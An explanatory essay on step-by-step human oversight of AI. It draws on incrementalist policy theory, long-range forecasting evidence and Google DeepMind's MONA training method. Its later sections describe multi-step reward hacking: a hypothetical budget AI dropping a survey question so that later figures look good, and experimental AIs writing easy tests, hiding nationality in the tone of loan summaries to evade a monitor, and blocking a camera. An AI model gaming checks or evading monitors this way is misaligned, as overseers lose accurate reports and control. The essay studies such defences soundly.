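# Step-by-step human oversight of AI without long-range prediction

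## What the scheme is and which predictions it is meant to replace

In step-by-step oversight, a person or institution keeps an AI system under human control by approving or rejecting each of its actions, watching the results and changing course if they are bad. Its appeal is that nobody has to predict where a long series of actions will lead. This matters most when an AI makes or recommends decisions with wide social effects, since those effects may take years to appear and people have a poor record of predicting them. Charles Lindblom and David Collingridge argued for small, correctable steps in public policy, and AI researchers have since built related ideas into how they train models.

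### Terms, and a health budget as an example

The overseer is the person or body that judges an AI's actions and can correct them, possibly with help from another AI. In training, the overseer may be a committee, a single rater or a piece of software. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use "overseer" for whatever produces the score the AI learns from.

A step is the unit of action that the overseer judges at one time. It can be as small as one tool call (a request from an AI to another program) or as large as a change of policy. Farquhar and colleagues end a step when the AI receives a score, or a response from its surroundings that could affect what it does next. They warn that a very long or consequential single step is very hard to evaluate, so cutting a plan into steps helps only if the steps are small enough to judge.

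Suppose a regional health service uses an AI to plan its spending. Once a month the AI proposes changes to the budget, and the board accepts, amends or rejects them. The board is the overseer, and each month's set of changes is one step. In March the AI proposes moving money from stop-smoking clinics to weekend surgery. The board will see within weeks whether the waiting lists for operations are getting shorter, but the effect on serious lung disease will take around ten years to show.

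This is a value-laden choice, meaning that its merit depends on what people ought to want, so no factual test can settle it. Even if the board knew every consequence, including that 400 people would get a new hip four months sooner and that ten years later 30 more people would have serious lung disease, it would still have to decide whether that was a good exchange.

The board can give foresight feedback, which judges an action before anyone has seen its consequences, or hindsight feedback, which judges it after the consequences, real or simulated, are in view. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define the foresight value of an interaction with an AI as the benefit a person expects, given what that person believes about the world once the interaction is over. The AI's output helps to form that belief, so a persuasive AI can earn a high rating without producing a good result. A single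 judgement may also mix the two. If the board reviews the March decision in June, it has hindsight about waiting lists but still only foresight about lung disease.

### Why the board seems to need a long-range forecast

The merit of the March proposal is the sum of its effects over time. Liang and colleagues similarly express a user's benefit as a discounted sum of rewards over a period long enough for the user to experience the outcomes. If the board stops the sum at three months, it counts nearly all of the gain from extra surgery and almost none of the harm from closing clinics. A planner that learned only from early results would always cut services whose benefits come late, because they would look like waste. The board therefore seems to need a ten-year forecast before it can vote.

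There is little direct evidence of how accurate such a forecast would be, because someone has to record the predictions and then wait for the outcomes. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, analysed forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular borders would change. All of these questions had answers by 2022.

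Tetlock and colleagues measured error with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table compares the forecasters with a rule that gives every country the same probability, set to how often the event actually occurred. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance, so the rule is a demanding benchmark.

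| Years ahead | Nuclear status: forecasters | Nuclear status: simple rule | Borders: forecasters | Borders: simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Error more than doubled between 5 and 25 years on both subjects. It rose partly because more events happen in 25 years than in five, and rare events are easier to score well on. Comparing the forecasters with the simple rule allows for this. On borders, their error was a third below the rule's at five years and only about an eighth below it at 25, so they lost most of their advantage. On nuclear status, they did slightly worse than the rule at five years and clearly better at 25. Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat the other forecasters, but specialists in border disputes did not. Tetlock and colleagues extend the trend to project that border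 forecasts would be no better than 50-50 guessing just after 50 years.

These figures probably overstate how well people can forecast, because Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance. In Tetlock's earlier and larger project, which looked one to five years ahead, specialists had trouble beating simple extrapolation on policy changes and economic indicators, which are more like a health budget than national borders are. However, the forecasters behind these figures spent only about a minute on each country and might have done better with more time. Other long-range forecasting exercises add little evidence. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving notes that most of them allow no comparison with a baseline and gave forecasters weak or unclear incentives to be accurate.

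The board also faces a different kind of question, because the effect of the cut to the clinics is harder to check than whether a border moved. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) studied predictions of this sort across 100 research projects. The average forecast was a fairly good guide to the measured effect, although forecasters tended to overestimate it. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. For longer horizons, David Bernard asked academics, experienced forecasters and lay people to predict the short- and long-run effects of interventions in randomised trials. Bernard reports on the funding site Manifund that all three groups were overconfident, though the experienced forecasters were less badly calibrated than the rest. A board might reasonably give some weight to an average of many forecasts, but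 it has much less reason to trust one confident expert.

### The feedback loop and its four conditions

Step-by-step oversight offers the board a way to proceed with weak forecasts. It works as a loop:

1. The AI proposes a step and gives its reasons.
2. The board judges the step and approves, amends or refuses it.
3. The service acts on what the board approved. Approval in March does not commit the board in April.
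4. The board observes the results, such as waiting times, clinic attendance and complaints.
5. The board corrects course. It may restore the clinics' money, alter the next step, or change the instructions under which the AI makes proposals.

The AI then makes its next proposal and the loop starts again. The hope is that the board will catch at a later stage what it missed earlier, so that a rough judgement is enough at first. This depends on four conditions.

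Errors have to be observable. If nobody counts the people who go back to smoking after a clinic closes, the board has nothing to observe. The board must also be able to distinguish the effect of the closure from other causes, since smoking rates also change with tobacco taxes and migration. Small steps make this harder, because a smaller change usually has a smaller effect.

The effects of a decision have to show up before the harm is too great to correct. By the time the March decision shows up in the lung disease figures, the board will have voted on about 120 monthly packages and will struggle to tell which one was the mistake.

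The overseer has to be able to undo the effects of the AI's steps. The board can restore a budget line in an afternoon, but rehiring experienced nurses who have left for other jobs takes longer, and nobody can make damaged lungs healthy again.

Finally, the overseer has to recognise the errors as errors. The board may have the right numbers and still misread them, particularly if the AI also writes the monthly report. Value-laden choices are harder to judge, because the figures show what happened but not whether it was an improvement. After a year of praise for short waiting lists, a board may come to see them as the purpose of the service.

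A proposal can meet these conditions for some of its effects and fail them for others. For example, the March package does well on surgery but badly on smoking.

### Three meanings of "substitute"

People who say that feedback can substitute for foresight may mean different things. They may mean that feedback makes long-range foresight unnecessary, so the board could vote on the clinics with no opinion about lung disease in ten years. They may mean that feedback reduces the foresight needed, so the board could manage with a cruder forecast or with forecasts for fewer decisions. Or feedback may only move the foresight to another point in the process, where someone or something still makes the prediction.

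Economics supplies a precise case in which long-range foresight becomes unnecessary. Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, argue that commentators mistake uncertainty about the long run for a need to predict it. In their model, a planner chooses a level, X, in every period, while the best level, θ, keeps changing. The planner loses ½(X − θ)² for being off target and another ½α(change in X)² for adjusting, where α sets the size of the adjustment penalty. Each period, the planner receives new forecasts of every future θ.

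If adjustment costs nothing (α = 0), the best policy is to set X at the expected current value of θ and ignore later periods. Short-run prediction is then a perfect substitute for long-run prediction. If adjustment is costly, early warning helps because the cost rises with the square of the change. Moving X by four units at once costs 8α, while four moves of one unit cost 2α. Millner and Heyen also asked how the planner would divide a fixed amount of forecast accuracy between near and distant periods. The planner put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead and, even when adjustment costs were very high, very little into forecasts beyond ten periods. This is good evidence that feedback reduces the foresight needed, at least for problems with this structure.

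Parts of the health budget do fit this pattern. Drug prices and winter admissions change for reasons outside the board's control, and the board can follow them month by month. The clinics don't fit, because the model assumes that the loss from a choice falls in the same period as the choice and that the planner sees it immediately. The board's action on the clinics takes ten years to have its effect, so a short-range forecast of that effect would come long after the board had acted. Millner and Heyen accept that one-shot decisions with a fixed delay between action and outcome benefit from forecasts that reach as far as the delay. The standard case is the farmer in the American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), who cannot change crops when the weather turns two months after planting. Millner and Heyen also limit their conclusions to actors whose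 choices do not strongly affect the uncertainties around them, which may exclude a health service that dominates care in its region.

A monthly budget can be adjusted, but each month's decisions can also have permanent effects. If the board changes its policy on clinics in April, a smoker who would have quit under that policy in March may still never try again.

Recent work on AI training moves long-range prediction from the AI to the overseer or to a simulator. In the method of Farquhar and colleagues, the overseer scores each action for its expected future usefulness, and the score must not depend on what the action turned out to cause. Training gives the AI no reason to plan for later rewards, so the overseer makes the long-range judgement. Liang and colleagues spare evaluators that judgement by showing them an outcome before they give a rating. Exposing real people to real consequences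 raises practical and ethical problems, so the outcome comes from a world model, a program that simulates what would probably happen. But a simulated result ten years out is a ten-year forecast. Liang and colleagues claim that the simulator's mistakes do not depend on what the AI told the user, which removes the AI's incentive to distort the prediction. This encourages honesty but does not make the ten-year forecast more accurate.

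The health board could replace its long-range forecast with another prediction without any special training method. It might track how many people quit smoking each month as an early sign of later disease, which relies on a belief about how closely the two are linked. Or it might approve the cut because it expects to be able to reopen the clinics next year, which is a prediction about nurses and the job market. Both questions are narrower than what the cut will do to the region's health in ten years, and the board may well be better at answering them. If so, the board now needs less foresight. But if the new question is just as hard and easier to overlook, the board is probably worse off, since it would at least have argued about a ten-year forecast.

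## The case from public policy for small steps

The idea of replacing one broad forecast with several narrower questions is older than AI. Governments have always had to make decisions that nobody could fully think through, and in the 1950s Charles Lindblom, an economist at Yale University, began to argue that officials were right not to try. His defence of small steps claims less for them than people often suppose. It also relies on there being many other people with their own reasons to notice a decision-maker's mistakes, which a board supervising an AI may lack.

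### Lindblom's two methods

Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of 'Muddling Through'*, imagined an official who has to set policy on inflation. The official could rank every relevant value, work out how much of each is worth how much of the others, and then compare every possible policy, from central control of all prices to a completely free market. Or the official could aim mainly to keep prices level, judge a few familiar policies by what similar small changes had done before, and choose one, expecting to repeat the process as conditions changed. Lindblom called the first approach the root method and the second the branch method, or "successive limited comparisons". Most later writers call the branch method incrementalism, which means making policy through small changes to the status quo and revising each in light of the results.

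Lindblom contrasted the two methods on five points:

| | Root method | Branch method |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Officials settle them before they analyse policies | Officials choose values and policies together |
| Means and ends | Officials fix the ends, then look for means | The two are hard to separate, so this order often fails |
| Test of a good policy | It is the best means to the chosen ends | Analysts agree on it, even if their aims differ |
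| Scope | Every important factor | Important outcomes, alternatives and values drop out |
| Theory | Officials often rely on it heavily | Comparison with earlier steps largely replaces it |

To use the root method, the health board would have to rank every health outcome, cost every possible mix of services and fund the best mix. It uses the branch method when it starts from last month's budget and argues about the clinics.

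Lindblom's main objection to the root method is that nobody can carry it out on a complex problem. The US federal budget document of the time ran to 2,000 pages, with many thousands more pages of committee hearings. Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, doubted that any person or committee could know the budget well enough to make all the necessary comparisons. Splitting the work among committees helps up to a point, but committees develop their own goals and subordinates sometimes misrepresent the facts. Officials who attempt the root method therefore still leave things out by accident.

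Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, concluded that the evidence for this criticism had grown stronger since 1959, both on the limits of individual thinking and on the effect of conflicting preferences on policy.

### Choosing values by choosing policies

Lindblom thought that people rarely settle their values before comparing their options. Someone buying a car compares actual cars without first deciding how much speed to trade for status, and may discover that looks matter only when choosing between two cars at the same price. Similarly, officials struggle to say how much inflation they would accept for a given fall in unemployment until they have particular policies in front of them.

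The board has probably never agreed how many hip replacements are worth one prevented case of lung disease, but it can still decide whether to move a certain sum out of the clinics this month. A member who thinks prevention matters more than surgery might vote for the move if the clinics are half empty and the waiting list is long. Members can also support the same package for different reasons, one to relieve pain and another to get people back to work. Lindblom regarded this kind of agreement as the usual test of a good policy, because a divided group has no common objective to test a policy against.

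This does away with the ranked list of values, but the board still depends on prediction. In a footnote to the 1961 chapter, Lindblom acknowledged that if officials define their objectives by choosing a policy, the rationality of the choice depends mainly on how accurately they predict its outcome. A board that votes for more surgery without knowing about the extra lung disease ends up with that disease without having weighed it against the surgery.

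Lindblom also expected officials to learn what they value by living with their decisions. This is often sensible, since a board may not know how much it minds long waits until it hears from patients. But experience can also lead a board to treat short waiting lists as the whole purpose of the service, and the branch method gives it no way to tell whether it has learned something or merely got used to the figures it sees most often.

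### Why small steps should avoid lasting mistakes

Lindblom claimed that a policy-maker who proceeds by small changes avoids "serious lasting mistakes", and gave four reasons. Acquisition Talk's *DoD should control R&D programs incrementally, not through lifecycle controls predicted up-front* (2020) quotes them in full to argue that the US Defense Department should stop managing research through forecasts of a whole program's life. The reasons are:

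1. Earlier steps have taught the policy-maker what further steps of the same kind will probably do.
2. The policy-maker never expects to solve the problem for good, so there is no need for big jumps that would require predictions "beyond his or anyone else's knowledge".
3. Each new step is a chance to test the predictions behind the previous ones.
4. The policy-maker can often put an error right fairly quickly, and more quickly than if the steps were more distinct and further apart.

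Only the second reason is about doing without predictions, specifically those that a big jump would need. The first and third assume that the policy-maker keeps making predictions about the next step and gets better at them. Lindblom is therefore claiming that small steps reduce the foresight a government needs by replacing long-range predictions with short-range ones that it can check.

All four reasons apply to weekend surgery. The service has added operating sessions before, and it can add a few more, count the operations, and cancel the sessions if the results disappoint. The reasons apply less well to closing clinics. The board may have closed a clinic before, but if it did so less than ten years ago, it has not yet seen most of the effect on lung disease. The board also cannot use April's vote to test March's prediction. Lindblom wrote only that a policy-maker can "often" remedy an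 error quickly, and closing clinics is an exception.

The word "small" can also mislead. *Assessing incrementalism* (Pal, 2011) quotes a 1953 book in which Robert Dahl and Lindblom allowed for larger changes too, provided that people know the consequences roughly as well as they know those of the present arrangements. By that definition, doubling the order for a familiar flu vaccine may be a smaller step than spending a tenth as much on an untried drug. A board that caps the money an AI can move each month limits the cost of a step without ensuring that anyone understands it.

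### Who notices what the board leaves out

Lindblom accepted that the branch method ignores important consequences, but argued that one body's omissions do little harm if another body attends to them. He wrote that in a society where people are free to organise, almost every interest has a "watchdog". These watchdogs can repair damage that others have done, or foresee and prevent it. Small steps help them because a group can more easily anticipate a rival's next move when it resembles the last one.

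The 1961 chapter describes a US president who proposes a large highway program for defence, traffic and economic development. The president ignores toll-road owners, who complain as soon as the plan reaches Congress. The president also ignores churches. Years later, clergy notice that people are out driving on Sundays and look for ways to bring them back. Lindblom adds that the clergy can respond without connecting the empty pews to the highway program.

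This partly answers the difficulty of tracing a rise in lung disease to one of the board's many monthly packages. Lung specialists who see that their wards are full can demand more money for stop-smoking services without knowing which package caused the rise. The board can therefore correct an error without finding its source, but the correction comes too late for the patients already on the wards, and the board may learn nothing about which kind of step to avoid next time.

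Lindblom conceded that one agency might destroy something of value before another could act, and that some watchdogs are too weak. Delay makes both problems worse. Patients waiting for a new hip can write to the board, but the people who will develop lung disease because of the March cut don't know that they will, so they cannot form a group.

Lindblom's later work was less optimistic about the watchdogs. Pal recounts that Lindblom came to believe that business interests dominate many decisions, and that by 1990 he argued that elites benefit from impairing how ordinary citizens think. If that is right, some interests go undefended because the people who hold them have learned not to press them. Pal also objects that the 1959 article took the United States as its model and assumed a degree of agreement on values that no longer exists.

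### Collingridge's search for correctable decisions

Karl Popper had defended a similar approach on philosophical grounds in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). His "piecemeal social engineering" means reforming one institution at a time, comparing the results with expectations and looking for mistakes. He advised reformers to tackle the worst evils first, since people agree more readily on what is intolerable than on what is ideal. A government that tries to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint changes so much at once that it cannot tell which change had which effect. The health board would have the same problem on a smaller scale if the AI's March package altered forty budget lines, because any of them could explain what happened in April.

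David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, drew on Popper and Lindblom. His book *The social control of technology* (1980) set out the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society could easily control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

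Collingridge proposed that people favour decisions they can correct later, because he thought it hopeless to try to forecast the harms better. The table lists four of his criteria, as Genus and Stirling describe them, and shows how they apply to the March proposal.

| Criterion | Meaning | Extra weekend surgery | Cutting the clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | How easily people can correct a particular error | High: the board cancels the sessions | Mixed: the money returns at once, the nurses may not |
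| Control cost | The cost of applying the remedy | Ending some staff contracts | Hiring and training a new team |
| Flexibility | How many options remain open afterwards | High if the service uses existing theatres | Higher if some clinics stay open |
| Insensitivity to error | How quickly people can find and fix a mistake, and how little it costs them meanwhile | High: problems show within weeks | Low: lung disease takes about ten years to show |

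The board can fill in most of this table without forecasting lung disease rates. It needs to know how its hospitals hire staff and how long each kind of result takes to arrive. Collingridge thought people could get much of this knowledge from experience with a whole class of decisions, even when they knew little about the case in front of them. His case studies included nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. All of them had long lead times, large units and high capital costs, and depended on specialised infrastructure, so mistakes were slow and expensive to correct.

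Correctable decisions usually cost more when they turn out to be right. Suppose the service can provide weekend surgery either by building a new operating theatre for £8 million and running it for £1 million a year, or by paying £2 million a year for overtime in its existing theatres. Over ten years, the new theatre costs £18 million and overtime costs £20 million. If the board decides after two years that weekend surgery was a mistake, it will have spent £10 million on the theatre but only £4 million on overtime. Ignoring interest and any resale value, overtime has the lower expected cost if the chance of such a mistake is above one in four.

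The board therefore still has to guess how likely it is to be wrong. Collingridge distrusted calculations with probabilities and offered a rougher rule, which was to choose the option with low fixed costs when nobody knows the control costs. But the board also needs some idea of when it would discover the mistake. If that took eight years, it would have spent £16 million either way, so overtime would have saved it nothing. Paying for flexibility makes sense when the mistake is discovered early, and the board cannot count on that with the clinics.

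Collingridge also described how acting on a forecast can make it look correct. In what he called the hedging circle, planners expect demand for electricity to grow and build power stations just in case. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand rises as forecast. Similarly, if the board adds operating sessions because the AI predicts more demand for surgery, doctors may refer more patients to fill them. The board would then see only evidence that the AI was right, even if it watched the results carefully.

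Collingridge also assumes that a better option is available when he advises against decisions that people cannot take in small steps. Genus and Stirling think climate change raises serious questions for his approach, because addressing it seems to require fast, large-scale change. They also point out that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how to give those people influence over it.

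### What later critics and supporters found

Critics have usually complained that incrementalism lacks goals, protects the status quo, suits only some problems and discourages analysis. According to Pal, Ian Lustick tried in 1980 to specify when organisations are likely to decide incrementally, Weiss and Woodhouse tried in 1992 to rebut the main criticisms, and Knott, Miller and Verkuilen used experiments in 2003 to test whether incremental decision-making holds up under uncertainty.

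The complaint about the status quo is the weakest of the four. In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), Lindblom replied that a quick succession of small changes can transform a policy sooner than an occasional big one. That is a good answer to critics who feared that small steps would achieve too little, but it is less comforting for anyone supervising an AI, because small steps can evidently add up to large effects.

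The more serious doubt is about which problems suit the method. Some policies work only when a government adopts them whole. Suppose a shared system of patient records saves money only once most of a region's hospitals use it. A board that tries it in one hospital will see costs and no savings, and if it follows those results it will cancel the project. To continue, it would have to believe in savings it had not yet seen. Computer scientists call this getting stuck at a local optimum. A search that accepts only small improvements can stop at the top of a low hill because every route to a higher one starts downhill.

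Such searches are nevertheless common in computing, which Bendor counts in Lindblom's favour. Bendor wrote in 1995 that incrementalism had faded away, but in 2015 he called that judgement badly wrong in one respect. Few people still use disjointed incrementalism, Lindblom's full strategy, but its main components, which are searching near the current solution, adapting repeatedly and drawing on many minds, are flourishing in computer science and operations research. He adds that practitioners often combine them with optimisation, which Lindblom associated with the root method. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from favourable conditions. A program can often try thousands of small changes, score each one immediately and discard the failures without harming anyone. The health board gets only twelve attempts a year, and its failures harm patients.

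Edward Woodhouse and Collingridge later argued for what they called intelligent trial and error, which puts more weight on preparing for mistakes. Applied to the clinics, it might mean closing them in one district first, keeping the nurses on other work and counting how many people quit smoking there and elsewhere. This would give the board a much better chance of learning something. It also requires somebody to suspect in advance that smoking is where the trouble will be. ("Adaptive management", a way of running a policy as a planned experiment, takes this further.)

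Pal also argues that limited knowledge does not by itself make people cautious. A politician who understands little may still want to look decisive, or may see the whole system as broken and gamble on a large reform. In Lindblom's account, policy moved slowly because many rivals had to be satisfied and each could obstruct the others. If Pal is right, removing the rivals removes much of the pressure that kept the steps small.

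### When an AI proposes the steps

In his 1979 article, Lindblom distinguished making small changes from letting many independent groups adjust to one another, which he called partisan mutual adjustment. Readers had tended to confuse the two. Step-by-step oversight of an AI clearly involves small changes, but it includes mutual adjustment only if somebody arranges for it.

An AI loosens one of the limits Lindblom started from. It can read a 2,000-page budget and compare thousands of items, so it has less need to leave things out. But it cannot report facts that nobody has collected or settle what a divided public ought to want. It will still omit some consequences and values, so it matters whether anyone else will address them.

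In the system Lindblom described, different bodies neglected different things, so when highway planners overlooked churches, the churches could object. If one AI drafts the health budget, writes the monthly report on its effects and answers the board's questions about both, then whatever it leaves out of the budget is likely to be missing from the report and the answers too. The nurses' union and the patients' groups could still object, unless they rely on the same AI to tell them what the budget contains. Genus and Stirling describe a field that depended on one source of advice. In the 1930s, the findings of the leading scientific authority on lead in the environment determined a limit for safe exposure that turned out to be wrong.

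Agreement also becomes weaker evidence that a policy is good. Lindblom could treat it as a test because people with different aims had reached it separately. If every member of the board has read the same summary, the vote may be unanimous only because the summary was persuasive.

The board may also have less say over values than it appears to. Lindblom argues that officials choose between values when they choose between particular policies. If the AI considers 500 possible budgets and sends the board three, it has already made most of that choice. The board could approve every step for years without seeing a budget in which the clinics grew.

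Speed is another difficulty. Lindblom worried that one agency might destroy something before another could respond, but the agencies he had in mind all worked at the pace of committees. An AI could propose hundreds of small changes a month, and a patients' group that meets four times a year could respond to very few of them, even if each change was similar to the last and easy enough to understand.

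The board can restore some of the missing opposition. It could publish each package before the vote, ask to see the options the AI rejected, and limit the number of changes to what outside groups can examine. It could also let some of those groups block a step. Genus and Stirling quote Collingridge's later view that learning by trial and error requires "disparate interest groups sharing power, each having a veto", whereas a board that approves an AI's proposals exercises a single veto. AI might even strengthen the watchdogs, since a small charity could use it for analysis that once only a government department could afford. That would help most if the charity's AI did not miss the same problems as the board's AI.

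None of this gives a say to people who do not yet know they will be ill. The board could appoint someone to argue for them, perhaps a public health officer with the power to delay a cut. But it would first have to decide which future patients needed an advocate, which would require some idea of who would be harmed.

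## Training an AI on approval of single steps

A veto over each month's package lets the health board block proposals it can recognise as bad, but it protects the board less well against an AI that has learned to earn a good score over several months. Suppose developers trained the budget AI on the health figures that followed its proposals. In March it proposes a shorter, cheaper patient survey that no longer asks about smoking. In April it proposes closing some clinics, and the figures still look good because nobody now counts smokers. The board could reasonably approve either package by itself. The AI could propose both without intending to deceive anyone, because training reinforces any pair of moves that leads to a high score.

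AI researchers have tried to remove the incentive for such schemes by training the AI on the overseer's forecast of each step's value rather than on the step's actual results.

### Christiano's approval-directed agents

The idea goes back to an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, *Approval directed agents* (2014), about a person called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each option if he thought about it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. Most safety researchers at the time assumed that an advanced AI would pursue a goal, and asked how to give it an acceptable one.

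In chess, an AI with the goal of winning plays the move most likely to win, whether or not anyone understands it. Arthur instead plays the move that Hugh would think best. Arthur therefore acts only on ideas that look good to both of them, so the ability of the weaker player limits how well Arthur plays.

Christiano thought this was often worth accepting because mistakes would do less damage. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur does mediocre work, which Hugh can notice. An AI with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the problem, because Hugh would correct it. Approval also leaves more decisions open, since Hugh evaluates actions as they come up rather than the whole future in advance. He can later approve changes to Arthur's design or even to who does the rating.

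The ratings still have to reflect how much is at stake. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur, the AI, is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that Hugh, the human who rates its actions, knows whether the bridge is safe. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur crosses. If Hugh would instead give −1,000 to driving onto a collapsing bridge, the expected rating falls to about −9 and Arthur takes a detour.

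Christiano advised Hugh to give the higher rating to whichever action he expects to have better consequences, so approval in this sense has included a forecast from the beginning.

### How MONA changes what the AI learns from

Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, turned the idea into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. A reward hack is multi-step if it takes at least two steps that work together, none of which would earn the score alone. The shorter survey followed by the clinic closures is an example.

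In reinforcement learning, an AI tries out actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and with the rewards that follow:

credit = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the action itself, r₂ is the reward for the next action, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Because an action also gets credit for the rewards that follow it, an AI can learn to accept a loss now for a larger gain later. It can also learn to drop a survey question in March because that improves the figures in April.

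Myopic optimization cuts off the later terms, so that credit = r₁. The survey scheme no longer pays, but neither does any worthwhile investment. MONA therefore adds one term:

credit = r₁ + approval

The approval term is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects. Later rewards still don't count. The AI can learn to take actions that have benefits in the distant future, but only if the overseer expected those benefits.

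Under MONA, the board does not have to recognize the survey scheme, as long as it sees no great benefit in dropping the question about smoking. It might still approve the shorter survey to save money, but April's misleading figures would not make the AI any more likely to propose it.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about control incentives. An AI has a control incentive over something if it could raise its score by controlling that thing directly. When an ordinarily trained AI chooses an action, it has a control incentive over the immediate situation and reward, and over all later ones until the task ends. A MONA-trained AI has one only over the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the approval for that action. The proof follows chains of cause and effect. An action in March changes the situation in April and May under either method, but under MONA nothing in April or May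 counts towards the March score. The AI still has an incentive to make the March proposal look good to the board, which is a serious weakness if it is better at predicting what the board will approve than the board is at judging the proposal.

If the approval term equals the future reward that the best possible behaviour would earn, MONA finds that behaviour. If it equals the future reward that a particular human expert would earn, the AI does at least as well as a perfect imitation of that expert, because at each point it can choose a better next action than the expert would. Both results assume that the estimates contain no errors.

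The control-incentive theorem describes what training rewards, but a trained AI does not always act accordingly. It might happen to learn the first half of a reward hack because that half scores well for some other reason. It might also use several steps to pursue goals it picked up elsewhere in its training, even though MONA gives it no incentive to do so.

### A worked example with three budget options

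Suppose the board's AI is choosing between three actions. Action A pays for one extra weekend of surgery, which is worth 1 now and nothing later. Action B expands the stop-smoking clinics, which is worth nothing now and 10 later. Action C closes clinics to pay for more surgery, which is worth 2 now and −20 later. The total values of A, B and C are therefore 1, 10 and −18.

Myopic training without approval would teach the AI to choose C, because 2 is the largest immediate reward. With approval added, the choice depends on the overseer's estimates of later value:

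| Overseer's estimates | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | AI chooses | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 2 − 20 = −18 | B | 10 |
| Too low for B (0.5 instead of 10) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 2 − 20 = −18 | A | 1 |
| Blind to C's harm (0 instead of −20) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 2 + 0 = 2 | B | 10 |
| Both errors | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 2 + 0 = 2 | C | −18 |

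An overseer who only underrates B loses a large benefit but does no harm, and one who only misses the harm from C does no harm either, provided that B still scores higher. The bad result requires both errors. In a real health service they might well occur together, since a board that doesn't think about lung disease will undervalue the clinics and also overlook the damage from closing them.

The estimates can be quite inaccurate as long as they rank the options correctly. An overseer who estimated B's later value at 2.5, a quarter of the true value, would still get B in every row. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a general condition of this kind for training on step scores. If the scores rank a worse action above the best one, training for the highest score leads to a worse outcome. If the two actions tie, training could produce either one.

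Ordinary reinforcement learning would find B without a forecast if its rewards accurately included all the later values. But suppose that closing the clinics also stops anyone from counting smokers, so the rewards include a later gain of 15 from C when the true effect is a loss of 20. Ordinary training then values C at 17 and chooses it. An overseer who doesn't know about the harm, but also sees no future benefit in closing clinics, gives C a score of 2, so the AI still chooses B. MONA can therefore work with an overseer who misses a danger, but not with one who mistakes it for an advantage.

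### Three experiments on multi-step reward hacking

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small environments, each built to contain a multi-step reward hack. Two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, and lasted two steps. In these, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted as credit for the first.

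In the coding environment, the AI wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The program's score was mostly the share of the AI's own tests that it passed. The AI could therefore cheat. For example, if the task was to recognise triangles with two equal sides, the AI could write ten correct tests that all used such triangles, then submit a program that always answered "true".

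Ordinary training taught the AI to write easy tests of this kind. Its measured score rose, but its programs did badly on tests it had never seen. The MONA-trained AI had a lower measured score, but its programs did better on the unseen tests. Both AIs tried the hack during training, so MONA worked even though its AI had discovered the hack.

In the second environment, the AI summarised a loan application, and a monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. The AI then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. The researchers generated the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

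The ordinarily trained AI beat 0.4 while triggering almost no penalties. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. For a teacher listed as Welsh, with an income of $61,468, expenses of $61,113 and a data label of "accept", it described the loan as relatively small and the job as stable. For a teacher listed as English, with identical finances but a label of "reject", it stressed the very low margin. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality on the applications, this AI's performance fell sharply, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA-trained AI scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

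The third environment was a simple grid in which an AI pushed boxes into a hole. The designers wanted the AI to push in one box, but it earned a point for every box. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in, so the AI could earn extra points by first using a box to block the camera. The researchers based the approval score on a calculation of how well an AI that behaved as intended would do from each position. They could make the overseer's foresight worse by adding random noise to the score, and vary how many steps ahead the AI received credit for.

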